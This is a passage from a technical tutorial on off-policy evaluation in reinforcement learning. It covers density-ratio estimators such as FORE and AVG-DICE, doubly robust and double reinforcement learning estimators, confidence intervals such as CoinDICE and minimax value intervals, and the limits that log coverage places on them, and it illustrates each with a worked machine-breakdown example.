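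Van der Laan and Kallus take the second course. Their method, FORE, applies the balance equation repeatedly and fits a function after each update. For a candidate ratio ω, the update is

(Bω)(s′,a′) = [ (1 − γ) · p0(s′) · π(a′|s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ d^D(s,a) · ω(s,a) · P(s′|s,a) · π(a′|s′) ] / d^D(s′,a′)

The true ratio w is the only ratio that B leaves unchanged. With continuous states, the analyst cannot calculate Bω pair by pair, but can sample from the distribution in its numerator. That distribution gives probability 1 − γ to starting pairs and the rest to the pairs that follow the logged transitions, weighted by ω. Estimating Bω is therefore an ordinary density-ratio problem, with samples from both the numerator and the denominator.

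Writing x for a state-action pair, the algorithm is:

1. For each logged next state, draw an action from the target policy, which gives the next pair x⁺. Set ω = 1 everywhere.
2. Weight each transition by ω(x), the current ratio at the pair where the transition begins.
3. Fit a function h by minimising log E_D[e^h(x)] − (1 − γ) · E[h(x₀)] − γ · E_D[ω(x) · h(x⁺)].
4. Set the new ω to e^h divided by its average over the log, and return to step 2.

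The first term of the loss increases when h is raised at pairs that are common in the log. The other two terms decrease when h is raised where runs start and where the weighted transitions lead. If the class places no restriction on h, the function that minimises the loss is the logarithm of Bω, up to a constant. The analyst fits one function at a time and needs neither the behaviour policy nor a test class. The loss is convex in h, so with a linear model every local minimum is global. The analyst can also use boosted trees or neural networks.

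For the machine and the two-value class, FORE converges within a few rounds:

| Round | Ratio, careful | Ratio, fast and Fault | Relative entropy to the true ratio | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.425 | 0.748 |
| 1 | 0.556 | 4.014 | 0.0060 | −0.011 |
| 2 | 0.501 | 4.385 | 0.0001 | −0.104 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 4.431 | 0.000001 | −0.116 |

The true value is −0.117. The class is not complete, and FORE converges anyway.

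### Why fitting does not spoil the convergence

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For two ratios it is

D(ω‖w) = E_D[ ω(x) · log( ω(x)/w(x) ) ]

and it is zero only if they agree throughout the log. The proof that B brings any candidate closer to w uses two general facts. If two distributions are mixtures in the same proportions, the relative entropy between them is at most the weighted average of the relative entropies between their components. And passing two distributions through the same random transition never increases the relative entropy between them, because added noise can only make them harder to tell apart.

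Bω and Bw both contain the same start distribution in proportion 1 − γ. The remaining share γ is the log, weighted by ω or by w and moved one step forward. Therefore

D(Bω‖w) = D(Bω‖Bw) ≤ (1 − γ) · 0 + γ · D(ω‖w)

and each exact update reduces the relative entropy to at most γ times its previous size.

Step 3 then replaces Bω with the member of the class closest to it in relative entropy. If the class of log-ratios is convex and contains log w, a version of Pythagoras' theorem applies:

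D(Bω‖w) ≥ D(Bω‖fit) + D(fit‖w)

The fit is thus at least as close to the true ratio as the update was. In the machine's first round, the update is 0.0683 from the true ratio. The fit is 0.0623 from the update and only 0.0060 from the true ratio, so leaving the class did not make the estimate worse.

Fitted Q-evaluation lacks this agreement between the update and the fit. The Bellman update shrinks the average distance between Q-functions under the target policy's occupancy, but the regression minimizes error under the distribution of the logged data. A fit with a small error on the logged data can therefore have a larger error under the target policy's occupancy.

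In the two-state example with γ = 0.95, half the records came from state 1, which the target policy leaves at once and never revisits, and each round multiplied the error by 1.14. If runs start equally often in the two states, the target policy spends only 2.5% of its discounted time in state 1. When the regression's records are weighted to match these proportions, each round multiplies the error by 0.956, so the estimates converge. Van der Laan and Kallus use fitted ratios in this way to stabilise fitted Q-evaluation.

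Relative entropy is partly a convenient choice. The update also contracts a family of other divergences, but relative entropy leads to a loss that the analyst can compute from samples. FORC, an earlier method for finite horizons, fitted the ratios by squared-error regression and needed a version of completeness for ratios.

### What the error bound contains

With n transitions and K rounds, van der Laan and Kallus prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the relative entropy between the estimate and the true ratio is at most a constant C times

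((1 + γ)/2)ᴷ · D₀ + ε/(1 − γ) + [log²(en)/(1 − γ)²] · [ r² + log(1/δ)/n ]

D₀ is the initial relative entropy, and the first term is what remains of it after K rounds. The second term depends on ε, the relative entropy between the true ratio and the nearest member of the class, which is zero under realizability. This term does not depend on the functions that the intermediate updates produce. The third term is sampling error. In it, r² measures the richness of the class and is of order d · log(n)/n for a linear model with d features.

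The error in the estimated value is proportional to the square root of this bound. Sampling error in the value therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√n and grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as it does for fitted Q-evaluation. The bound gives a conservative estimate of the number of rounds needed. At γ = 0.99 with 10,000 transitions, its first term becomes negligible after about 1,840 rounds.

The constant C is a bigger concern because it can grow with a power of e^(2R), where R bounds how far the log-ratio can be from its average. The guarantee is therefore weak when the ratios are very unequal. The proof also assumes that the class of log-ratios is convex, which is not true for ordinary neural networks, and that each round of fitting finds an exact minimum.

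The log must cover the target policy, although a variant called coverage-stopped FORE allows gaps by estimating only the reward earned before the policy leaves the covered region. The true ratio must also be positive throughout the log, since FORE models its logarithm. A deterministic target policy violates this condition wherever the log contains an action the policy would not take, unless the analyst restricts the data to state-action pairs the policy would visit. Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that the ratio may be harder to estimate than the Q-function when the policy is nearly deterministic or overlap is weak.

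### Two tests built to separate the assumptions

Van der Laan and Kallus constructed two problems in which the class of Q-functions contains the true one but is not complete. The first adapts a 1995 counterexample by Leemon Baird, with six upper states and one lower state. The true ratio is 0.22 in each upper state and 15.8 in the lower one. With unlimited data, fitted Q-evaluation multiplies its error by 2.103 in each round, but weighting its regression by the FORE ratios lowers the factor to 0.801. FORE converges to the true ratio.

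The second problem has one continuous state variable, one continuous action and Gaussian noise. The ratio estimators shared a class with three features, one of which was the true log-ratio. The Q-function methods had a class of the same size, and it included the true Q-function. Over 300 repetitions with 10,000 transitions each, the errors were:

| Method | What it uses for the value | Root-mean-square error of the value |
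|---|---|---|
| Minimax Q-learning | Q-function | 0.025 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation weighted by FORE | Q-function | 0.052 |
| Uehara and colleagues' state-action ratio | Ratio | 0.319 |
| FORE | Ratio | 0.428 |
| DualDICE | Ratio | 0.543 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, unweighted | Q-function | 41,800 |

Minimax Q-learning, the companion to Uehara and colleagues' ratio method, checks candidate Q-functions against a class of weights. The saddle-point methods had favourable tuning.

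FORE estimated the ratio most accurately at every sample size, but Uehara and colleagues' method gave more accurate value estimates. This may be because only some errors in a ratio affect the estimated reward. A saddle-point loss with suitable test functions penalises those errors, whereas relative entropy penalises errors everywhere. When van der Laan and Kallus raised γ, the errors of all three direct ratio estimates grew roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), while minimax Q-learning and the weighted version of fitted Q-evaluation were less sensitive. The experiment therefore supports using FORE to supply weights for fitting a Q-function more strongly than using it by itself to estimate value.

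### Calibrating a fitted ratio

A fitted ratio may rank state-action pairs correctly but get the sizes wrong. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* corrects the sizes after fitting. The paper calls a ratio calibrated if, among all pairs with the same fitted ratio, applying the update B once gives that same ratio on average. The true ratio is calibrated because B leaves it unchanged.

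Isotonic calibration applies a nondecreasing function to the fitted ratios. It finds the function by running FORE with the fitted ratio as the only input. The correction can rescale the ratios, cap the largest or merge neighbouring values, but it cannot reverse their order. The fitted values need sorting only once. Each round of FORE then pools neighbours whose new values would be out of order, which takes little computation.

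In the machine example, squaring single-sample residuals gave ratios of 0.513 for careful steps, 3.33 for Faults and 4.62 for fast steps, and a value of 0.288 instead of the correct −0.117. With unlimited data, calibration would recover the true ratios and value, because a nondecreasing function can map both 3.33 and 4.62 to 4.4375, the true ratio for Faults and fast steps. If the faulty estimate had given careful steps and Faults the same ratio, no function of it could have separated them.

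The paper bounds the average absolute error of a ratio by the sum of its calibration error and its refinement error, divided by 1 − γ. Refinement error is the error that would remain after the best possible transformation of the fitted values. Isotonic calibration reduces only the calibration error, which shrinks at roughly the rate n^(−1/3).

The tests covered four estimators on twelve pairings of a log with a target policy for simulated robots, and on CartPole with four behaviour policies. NeuralDICE is an implementation of Yang and colleagues' regularised Lagrangian. The mean absolute errors in value were:

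| Estimator | Robots, before | Robots, after | CartPole, before | CartPole, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORE with neural networks | 0.465 | 1.03 | 0.123 | 0.133 |
| DualDICE | 1.90 | 0.495 | 0.212 | 0.124 |
| Uehara and colleagues' state-action ratio | 0.685 | 0.579 | 0.183 | 0.127 |
| NeuralDICE | 8.91 | 0.741 | 0.186 | 0.0568 |

After calibration, the average error of the four estimators on the robots fell from 2.99 to 0.71, but about 90% of that improvement came from NeuralDICE, whose error had been very large. FORE was the most accurate estimator before calibration and became worse after it. Some of the gain may also come from combining fits rather than from calibration, because the calibrated estimate is the median of ten fits on different parts of the log, while the uncalibrated one is a single fit on all of it.

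The effect of calibration also depended on how unequal the original weights were. On the robots, calibration cut the mean error by 81% where the effective sample size was at least half the number of records, and by 75% where it was between a tenth and a half. It raised the error by 17% where the effective sample size was below a tenth of the number of records. *Bellman Calibration* suggests corrections with fewer free parameters for logs with limited coverage.

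An analyst can estimate calibration error on held-out records without knowing the true value, and a large error shows that something is wrong with the ratio. But a small error is not evidence that the estimated value is right. For FORE on the robots, the measured calibration error fell from 63.9 to 0.24 while the error in value more than doubled.

### AVG-DICE: averaging the trajectory weights

The stationary ratio is an average of trajectory weights over the routes to a state. Che and colleagues estimate it from that average directly, without using the balance equation. For a log of n transitions from m runs, their estimate of the state ratio is

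u(s) = (1 − γ) · (n/m) · average of γᵗ · W₀:ₜ₋₁ over all visits to s

Here t is the step of the visit and W₀:ₜ₋₁ is the product of the action ratios from the steps before it. The factor n/m, the average length of a run, appears because the denominator is the log's undiscounted distribution.

When states seldom repeat, AVG-DICE uses least squares to fit a function that predicts γᵗ · W₀:ₜ₋₁ from s. The targets are fixed before training, unlike those of fitted Q-evaluation or FORE. The only remaining part of the saddle-point problem is one extra number, which training adjusts to keep the average ratio near 1. For linear functions, Che and colleagues prove that training converges to the same solution as a regression on the true ratio with the same penalties.

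In return, the analyst again has to know the behaviour policy and compute products of action ratios. If every state has its own stored average, averaging does not reduce the variance for rewards that depend only on the state, because replacing the weights at a state with their average leaves their sum unchanged. The estimate is then identical to step-wise importance sampling, which is right on average but suffers from the curse of horizon. Any improvement has to come from the regression, which smooths the weights across similar states but introduces some bias. Where rewards also depend on the action, as they do for the machine, the analyst must also multiply the state ratio by the action ratio.

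The noise in the regression targets depends on how much the two policies differ. In Che and colleagues' continuous tasks, the behaviour policy is the target policy with twice the variance in its Gaussian noise. The mean square of the action ratio is then 1.15 for each dimension of the action, or 2.37 per step for a robot with six independently controlled joints. Discounting at γ = 0.95 reduces this to 2.14, so the mean square of the targets still more than doubles with every step. Che and colleagues tuned AVG-DICE on 4,000 transitions, or 40 runs of 100 steps. So few runs will almost never include the rare, enormous weights that keep the averages correct at late steps.

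AVG-DICE nevertheless did well in the paper's tests on classic control problems and simulated MuJoCo robots. It had the lowest error on most tasks, was comparable to the best rivals on Hopper and CartPole, and settled fastest. Most of the other ratio estimators, including BestDICE, did worse than a Q-function learned by temporal differences with no correction for the mix of states. This reflects poorly on ratio estimation as a whole, although the competing ratio estimators used their published settings, while AVG-DICE used settings chosen for this data.

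When Che and colleagues varied the amount of data and the behaviour policy at γ = 0.95, AVG-DICE mostly kept its lead or stayed level. On the simulated robot Walker, it lost its lead when they changed the discount factor, and it also became less reliable on very long runs. Higher discount factors and longer runs both increase the influence of long products of weights, so some loss of accuracy is expected. Che and colleagues point out that a new discount factor changes every regression target, and they recommend re-tuning each time. They chose their own settings by measuring the error against the true value, as Zhang, Liu and Whiteson did.

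### Ratios for many policies at once

A hospital or factory may want to compare dozens of candidate policies, and each of the methods above has to start again for every one. The successor measure offers a way to share the work. For a policy π, M^π(x₀,x) is the expected discounted number of visits to the pair x after starting from x₀. Averaging it over the target policy's starting pairs gives its occupancy, apart from the factor 1 − γ, and so

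w(x) = (1 − γ) · E[M^π(x₀,x)] / d^D(x)

In the machine example, the expected discounted number of visits to Fault in a run under the new policy is 1.406. Multiplying this by 0.1 and dividing by Fault's share of the log, 0.0317, gives a ratio of 4.4375, as before.

In 2021, Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup used a related idea in an estimator called SR-DICE, which first learns features that predict future visits and then fits the ratio as a linear function of those features. According to Che and colleagues, it had lower errors than other ratio estimators but did worse than a deep Q-function learned by temporal differences. The features must also be trained beforehand, which adds computation and another source of error.

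Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, extend the connection to a whole family of policies. They start from a model trained on transitions without rewards, in which a vector z selects a policy π_z. The model approximates M^π(x₀,x)/d^D(x) by the inner product of two learned vectors, F(x₀,z) and B(x), where B is now a set of features and not the update above. The ratio for any policy in the family is then

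w(x) ≈ (1 − γ) · E[F(x₀,z)] · B(x)

For a new policy, the analyst only has to average F over starting pairs. This is called "zero-shot" because it requires no further training. The inner product can be negative, so Asadulaev and colleagues pass it through a function that makes it positive, then rescale the ratios to average 1.

They use the ratios to search for a good z when a new task arrives. Their method, ZOL, maximises the estimated reward minus penalties for very unequal ratios and for moving far from the initial z. On 16 simulated control tasks, the policies it chose had an average return of 627. The same kind of model without the search averaged 593, and LoLA, a method that runs policies in the environment during its search, averaged 617. On a benchmark of longer tasks, the average success rate rose only from 0.45 to 0.47, and the results for individual tasks varied by much more than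 0.02.

These results measure the quality of the chosen policies and are only weak evidence about the accuracy of the estimated values, because a rough estimate can be enough to pick a better policy. Performance was best with few search steps and declined slightly with more, which suggests that a longer search begins to exploit errors in the ratio. Asadulaev and colleagues also note that the correction can do little when the learned vectors represent the ratio badly or the task requires behaviour outside the data. The formula also covers only policies that some z can select, which limits its use for evaluation, because a treatment rule written by doctors or statisticians may not be one of them.

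## Combining the ratio with a value function, and putting an interval around the estimate

An analyst can estimate a policy's value from either a density ratio or a Q-function, and the estimate of one can be wrong where the other is right. With both, the analyst can use each to correct the other. The same calculation also measures how far chance variation in the log may have shifted the result.

### Ratios as test functions

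The state-action ratio estimator of Uehara and colleagues is called minimax weight learning. It looks for the ratio whose worst violation of the balance equation is smallest, with candidate Q-functions as the test functions. They also swapped the two roles. Their minimax Q-learning looks for a Q-function q and tests it with candidate ratios g:

M(q,g) = E_D[ g(s,a) · (r + γq(s′,π) − q(s,a)) ]

The expression in brackets is the Bellman error of q. For the true Q-function it averages zero at every state-action pair, so M is zero whatever g is. If g is the true ratio w, the weighted log has the target policy's occupancy, and the balance equation gives

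M(q,w) = ρ(π) − (1 − γ) · E[q(s₀,π)]

which is the error of the value estimate computed from q. The two methods mirror each other throughout:

| | Minimax weight learning | Minimax Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Function learned | Ratio | Q-function |
| Test functions | Candidate Q-functions | Candidate ratios |
| Equation tested | Balance equation | Bellman equation |
| What the test class must contain | True Q-function | True ratio |
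| Value estimate | Average of w · r over the log | (1 − γ) times the average of q at the start |
| Data the loss ignores | Rewards | Starting states |

The choice of test class matters here too. If the true ratio is the only test function, a constant Q-function can pass. For the machine, q = −1.17 in both states has zero loss and gives the correct value of −0.117, although the true Q-value in Fault is −19.14. If the test class contains every function up to a certain average size, the worst violation becomes the average squared Bellman error, which can be estimated from a log only if the log has two independent next states for each state-action pair. Uehara and colleagues therefore attribute the double-sampling problem to a test class that is too rich.

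When both functions are linear in the same features, the two methods return identical value estimates. The Q-function then matches the one from least-squares temporal-difference learning, a much older method.

Results differ with other function classes, and neither the ratio nor the Q-function always gives the better estimate. In Uehara and colleagues' CartPole test, minimax Q-learning appeared to be the most accurate of four methods, ahead of minimax weight learning, the state-ratio method and DualDICE. Minimax Q-learning also did much better than the ratio methods in van der Laan and Kallus's continuous problem. But in Yang and colleagues' experiments, value estimates from the ratio were much better than those from the Q-function.

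### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator uses both functions. For an estimated ratio ŵ and an estimated Q-function q̂, it is

R(ŵ,q̂) = (1 − γ) · E[q̂(s₀,π)] + E_D[ ŵ(s,a) · (r + γq̂(s′,π) − q̂(s,a)) ]

The first term is the Q-function's estimate of the policy's value, and the second corrects it using the weighted Bellman errors in the logged data. The formula reduces to the Q-function's estimate when ŵ is zero and to the ratio's estimate when q̂ is zero. It is the Lagrangian of the linear program behind the DICE estimators, evaluated at q̂ and ŵ.

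For the machine, a suitable wrong Q-function equals 10 in Normal for every action and 0 in Fault, and a suitable wrong ratio equals 1 everywhere.

| Ratio | Q-function | First term | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | −0.117 | 0 | −0.117 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1.117 | −0.117 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | −0.252 | 0.748 |

If the Q-function is correct, the correction averages to zero under any weights. After a fast step, for example, the machine has an 80% chance of staying in Normal, which gives a Bellman error of 3.23, and a 20% chance of breaking down, which gives an error of −12.94. Weighted by their probabilities, these errors average to zero.

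The wrong Q-function has average Bellman errors of 0 for careful steps, −0.8 for fast steps and −5.5 for Faults. The right ratio weights them by the new policy's occupancy, which gives 0.4297 × (−0.8) + 0.1406 × (−5.5) = −1.117. Adding this to the first term exactly cancels its overestimate. When both functions are wrong, the estimate is 0.748, the old policy's value, so the correction has not helped.

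Uehara and colleagues express the error as a product. Since R(w,q̂) equals ρ(π) for any q̂, subtracting it from R(ŵ,q̂) leaves

R(ŵ,q̂) − ρ(π) = E_D[ (ŵ − w) · (r + γq̂(s′,π) − q̂(s,a)) ]

Let e = Q^π − q̂ be the error of the Q-function. By the Bellman equation, r averages to Q^π(s,a) − γQ^π(s′,π) at each pair, and so

R(ŵ,q̂) − ρ(π) = E_D[ (ŵ − w) · (e(s,a) − γe(s′,π)) ]

Every term contains an error in the ratio multiplied by an error in the Q-function, so halving both errors everywhere reduces the error in the value to a quarter. In the last row of the table, the ratio is too low by 3.4375 for both fast steps and Faults, and the formula gives 0.266 + 0.599 = 0.865, the difference between 0.748 and −0.117. Van der Laan and Kallus obtain an error bound of the same product form when they combine a FORE ratio with a fitted Q-function.

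### When both functions are wrong

A product of two errors is small only if the errors are small. Used alone, the biased ratio from squaring single-sample residuals gives the machine a value of 0.288. Adding a Q-function changes this estimate by an amount that depends on the gap the Q-function puts between Normal and Fault. The true gap is about 18.

If the Q-function's estimate of the gap is 10, the combined estimate is 0.062, which is closer to the truth than the estimate without the Q-function. If its estimate of the gap is 40, the combined estimate is −0.614, and the error is 0.496, compared with 0.405 without the Q-function.

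This may be why Yang and colleagues saw no improvement over the ratio alone when they combined it with a Q-function. A better Q-function might still help, but adding a second model could also make the estimate worse.

### Double reinforcement learning

Kallus and Uehara asked how accurate any estimator could be if the process is Markov and its rules stay the same over time. For n transitions, the lowest attainable variance is V/n in large samples, where

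V = E_D[ w(s,a)² · (r + γV^π(s′) − Q^π(s,a))² ]

This limit applies to all "regular" estimators, meaning those that don't behave erratically when the process changes by an undetectably small amount. Knowing the behaviour policy does not lower the limit. If the analyst has only a sample of starting states, the limit includes another term for how much the value varies among them.

V depends on how unpredictable each step's outcome is and how heavily the ratio weights the step. Careful steps contribute nothing, because their outcome is certain. For a log from one long run of the old policy, fast steps contribute 80 and Faults 34, so V is about 114. Most of the uncertainty is about how often fast running causes a breakdown.

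The estimator that reaches the limit is called double reinforcement learning. It is the doubly robust formula with a particular way of fitting the two functions, called cross-fitting. If the analyst fitted them on the same records used in the final average, they would partly fit the noise in those records. Cross-fitting prevents this:

1. Split the recorded runs at random into two halves.
2. Fit a ratio and a Q-function on each half separately.
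3. Calculate each record's contribution with the functions fitted on the other half.
4. Average the contributions over all records.

If there is only one long run, Kallus and Uehara divide it into four consecutive stretches and evaluate each with functions fitted on a stretch that is not next to it. This works if the process's dependence on its past fades quickly enough for separated stretches to be almost independent.

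The Q-function also removes the variance caused by correlation between steps. Faults tend to come in streaks, so the weighted rewards of neighbouring steps are correlated. Even with the exact ratio, the ratio-only estimate on the machine's long run has a variance of about 136/n. With the true Q-function, the variance falls to 114/n, because the past doesn't help predict the Bellman errors and they are therefore uncorrelated over time.

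The estimated density ratio and value function can converge slowly. Both must approach the true functions, and the product of their root-mean-square errors must shrink faster than 1/√n, which happens if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, while 1/√n is 0.01. This allows the use of flexible machine-learning methods, whose errors usually shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

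### The normal interval and its hidden bias

Under these conditions the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true value, and a 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √(V̂/n)

where V̂ is the average of the squared, weighted Bellman errors. An interval's coverage rate is the share of repeated logs for which it would contain the true value, here ideally 95%.

With 1,000 transitions from the machine and an estimate equal to the true value, the interval runs from −0.78 to 0.54. It excludes the old policy's value of 0.748 but includes zero, so we can't tell whether the new policy loses money. Excluding zero would take about 32,000 transitions.

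The estimate converges to the true value if either the estimated density ratio or the estimated value function converges to its true value, but the interval's coverage guarantee requires both to converge, and fast enough. The interval's width accounts for chance variation but not for any remaining bias. If the bias equals one standard error, a nominal 90% interval covers the true value about 74% of the time. At two standard errors, coverage falls to 36%.

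Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, demonstrate the problem with three states on a circle. They added random errors of a chosen size to the true ratio and Q-function, then computed nominal 90% intervals for 200 simulated logs at each setting. When the errors shrank as 1/√n, the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. When the errors shrank as n^(−1/4) or n^(−1/6), the intervals missed it too often.

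By the product formula, two errors of order n^(−1/4) can produce a bias of order 1/√n, which shrinks at the same rate as the interval's width. If both errors are of order n^(−1/6), the bias can be of order n^(−1/3). The interval then narrows faster than the bias shrinks, so more logged data makes coverage worse.

Real problems may well fall into this range. For a Q-function with smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and a state with d measurements, Shi and colleagues give a typical error of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). This shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) only if d is less than 2β. With the 14 measurements in the vasopressin study, the Q-function would need more than seven derivatives. Shi and colleagues expect the ratio to be even harder to learn.

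Their remedy is to correct the estimated Q-function, q̂, before using it. They estimate a conditional density ratio, which is the occupancy ratio for runs that start at a given state-action pair. They use it to correct q̂ at that pair, just as the ordinary ratio corrects the overall value. The bias of the final estimate is then of the order of a product of three errors, and repeating the correction adds further factors.

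The estimate converges if any one of the three functions does, a property called triple robustness. In the circle example, the intervals reached 90% coverage even with the slower rates. The drawback is that one function takes two state-action pairs instead of one, so the machine example would need nine numbers instead of the ordinary ratio's three.

### CoinDICE

Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, build an interval without estimating a variance or knowing the behaviour policy. They use empirical likelihood, a statistical method that considers slightly altered versions of the log:

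1. Give each of the n records a weight. Equal weights represent the log as it is.
2. Allow every set of weights whose divergence from equal weights is at most ξ/n.
3. For each set, solve the linear program for the policy's value as if the records occurred in those proportions.
4. Take the lowest and highest values as the ends of the interval.

For a 95% interval, ξ is 3.84, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. If the divergence is the mean squared relative change in the weights, the typical change allowed with 1,000 records is about 6%. For a plain average, this rule moves the result by at most 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which gives the ordinary interval. In the machine example, the lower end comes from giving slightly more weight to breakdowns and failed repairs.

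The best weights for each end of the interval have a formula, so the analyst can find both ends by solving two saddle-point problems instead of trying the sets of weights one by one. The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws many new logs from the records with replacement and repeats the whole estimation on each.

The proof that coverage approaches the intended level assumes independent transitions and a unique solution. Dai and colleagues note that their results may extend to fast-mixing processes. Shi and colleagues later objected that successive steps of a run are typically dependent, and that empirical likelihood can fail on dependent data unless it is adjusted.

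Another assumption is that the features used to test the balance equation introduce no error. With a limited set of features, the program enforces only some of the balance conditions. Dropping conditions from a maximisation can only raise the maximum, so any resulting error makes the new policy look better than it is. Dai and colleagues bound this error by twice the largest error in the best approximation of Q^π from the features, then set it to zero in the rest of the analysis. They also derive an interval that is valid for finite logs, but it is so conservative that they used the large-sample version in their tests.

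The CoinDICE paper compares its intervals with three others based on step-wise importance sampling, one each from the bootstrap, Student's t-test and Bernstein's inequality. Coverage was measured as the share of intervals, over 200 generated logs per setting, that contained the true value. The first task was a choice between two arms, with no later consequences. CoinDICE's coverage was close to the intended level and its intervals were especially narrow. The bootstrap and t-test intervals also had nearly correct coverage, except on small logs.

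The differences were larger on FrozenLake, a grid world with very random movement, and on Taxi. In FrozenLake, the old policy's value was 0.24 and the new policy's was 0.74. CoinDICE had more accurate coverage and narrower intervals than the other methods on both tasks.

On Reacher, with neural networks and 25 runs of 100 steps, its coverage fell short of the intended level but was still better than the alternatives'. Dai and colleagues suspect that training did not reach the optimum. The test was also lenient. They measured coverage against the median estimate of a large ensemble of networks trained on the logged data, so an error common to all the networks would not have counted as a miss.

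### Small logs

Intervals justified by large samples can be badly wrong when an important event is rare. Suppose the machine's log has only 50 steps, starting in Normal. About 36% of such logs contain no breakdown. Any reweighting of a log without breakdowns describes a machine that never breaks down, so the new policy's value appears to be exactly 1.5. If the analyst stores a separate value for each pair, CoinDICE, the bootstrap and the normal formula all return an interval of zero width at 1.5, although the true value is −0.117.

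Concentration inequalities avoid this by using the largest possible range of the rewards and weights instead of the variation seen in the log. They hold at any sample size but can give very wide intervals. With trajectory weights, the range grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) reports experiments in which bounds based on importance sampling were much wider than those of its own method, while bootstrap intervals were narrower but often missed the true value.

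### Intervals for errors in the function class

If the chosen class of functions lacks the right one, more data does not remove the resulting error. *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (Jiang and Huang, 2020) constructs an interval for this error from the doubly robust formula, R(ŵ,q). When q is the true Q-function, Q^π, the formula equals ρ(π) for any ratio ŵ, so if a class of candidate Q-functions contains Q^π, ρ(π) lies between the smallest and largest values of R(ŵ,q) over that class.

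For the machine, suppose the analyst assumes only that being in Normal is worth between 10 and 25 more than being in Fault, a range that includes the true gap of 18. The table also shows the result for a range of 20 to 30, which does not include it.

| Ratio used | Estimate from the ratio alone | Interval, gap 10 to 25 | Interval, gap 20 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions corrected, states not | 1.136 | −0.61 to 0.44 | −0.96 to −0.26 |
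| Ratio from squared single samples | 0.288 | −0.28 to 0.06 | −0.39 to −0.16 |
| True ratio | −0.117 | −0.117 | −0.117 |

When the range is correct, every interval contains the true value, and a better ratio narrows the interval. The analyst can therefore search a class of ratios for the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound. The first two intervals miss the true value if the range is wrong.

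The argument also works with the roles reversed. If the class of ratios contains the true one, ρ(π) lies between the smallest and largest values of R(w,q) over that class, for any q. Jiang and Huang show that the two constructions lead to essentially the same pair of numbers in opposite order. The range between these numbers therefore contains the true value if either class contains its true function, and its length shows how misspecified the other class is. If both classes are misspecified, the range is not guaranteed to contain the true value.

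These bounds assume unlimited data. Jiang and Huang derive corrections for sampling error but consider them too loose in practice, and they use the bootstrap in their experiments. If the target policy would do something that the log doesn't contain, the ratio does not exist, so the interval is valid only if the class of Q-functions is right.

### Newer methods and what each interval assumes

*PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to construct intervals from real and synthetic data combined. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses intervals for problems small enough to list the states and actions in a table.

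*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs an interval for the return of a single run from a given starting state. A hospital could use it to estimate the range of outcomes for one patient, while a confidence interval for ρ(π) concerns the average over patients. The stationary ratio alone does not give this range, so the method also fits a model of the whole distribution of returns. It sets part of the log aside for calibration, repeats the procedure on many subsamples, and keeps the returns that fall inside a large enough share of the resulting intervals.

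The main constructions allow for different errors:

| Interval | Error it allows for | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal interval from double reinforcement learning | Sampling | Ratio and Q-function both converge fast enough, and the log is large |
| CoinDICE | Sampling | Features can represent the Q-function, records are nearly independent, training finds the optimum, and the log is large |
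| Minimax value interval | A wrong class for one of the two functions | The other class contains its true function, and sampling error is negligible or handled separately |

All three also assume that the recorded state is complete and that the transition probabilities will be the same after deployment. In the vasopressin study, an interval would not account for an unrecorded factor that affected both the doctors' decisions and the patients' recovery. Reweighting a log also cannot reveal the effect of an action that nobody took.

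*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a narrow interval centred above the old policy's value as a sign that deployment is safe. That reading is sound only if the interval's assumptions hold. In the machine example, the interval from −0.39 to −0.16 is much narrower than the one from −0.61 to 0.44, but only the wider one contains the true value.

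## Coverage: what the log cannot reveal

All these estimators and intervals need records of whatever the target policy would do. Better fitting cannot make up for missing records, as a version of the machine example proves.

### Two machines with the same log

Suppose the old policy never ran the machine fast. However long the log is, every record in it is a careful step in Normal that earns 1 and leaves the machine in Normal. A machine that can run fast without harm could have produced this log, and so could one that breaks down on every fast step. The new policy runs fast in half its Normal steps, so its value is 1.5 on the first machine and −3.675 on the second.

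An estimator computes its answer from the log, the two policies and perhaps some random numbers. All of these are the same for both machines, so the answer has the same distribution for both. The two true values are 5.175 apart, so the distances from any answer to the two values add up to at least 5.175. The average error is therefore at least 2.59 on at least one of the machines, and a longer log doesn't reduce it. A fitted Q-function still returns a number for fast steps, but that number comes from the choice of function class, not from any record.

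### Absent coverage and thin coverage

Chen and colleagues distinguish absent coverage from thin coverage. Coverage is absent if the target policy would visit state-action pairs that the log can never contain, so the full ratio does not exist. It is thin if the ratio exists but has no upper bound. The most favourable case is a ratio bounded by a constant. With finitely many states, any ratio that exists is bounded, but the bound may be too large to help.

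| How often the old policy runs fast in Normal | Largest ratio | What 1,000 independent records count as |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 365 |
| 1% | 43 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 430 | 4 |
| Never | Does not exist | No estimate possible |

A longer log solves the problem in the first three rows, though the length needed grows from row to row. It does not solve the problem in the last row, where coverage is absent. According to Chen and colleagues, absent coverage is commonly misdiagnosed as thin coverage with a large variance. Capping the largest weights can make an estimate more stable, but it doesn't supply the missing data. Treating thin coverage as absent wastes information, because bounds designed for absent coverage are wider than thin coverage requires.

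### Capping the ratio when coverage is thin

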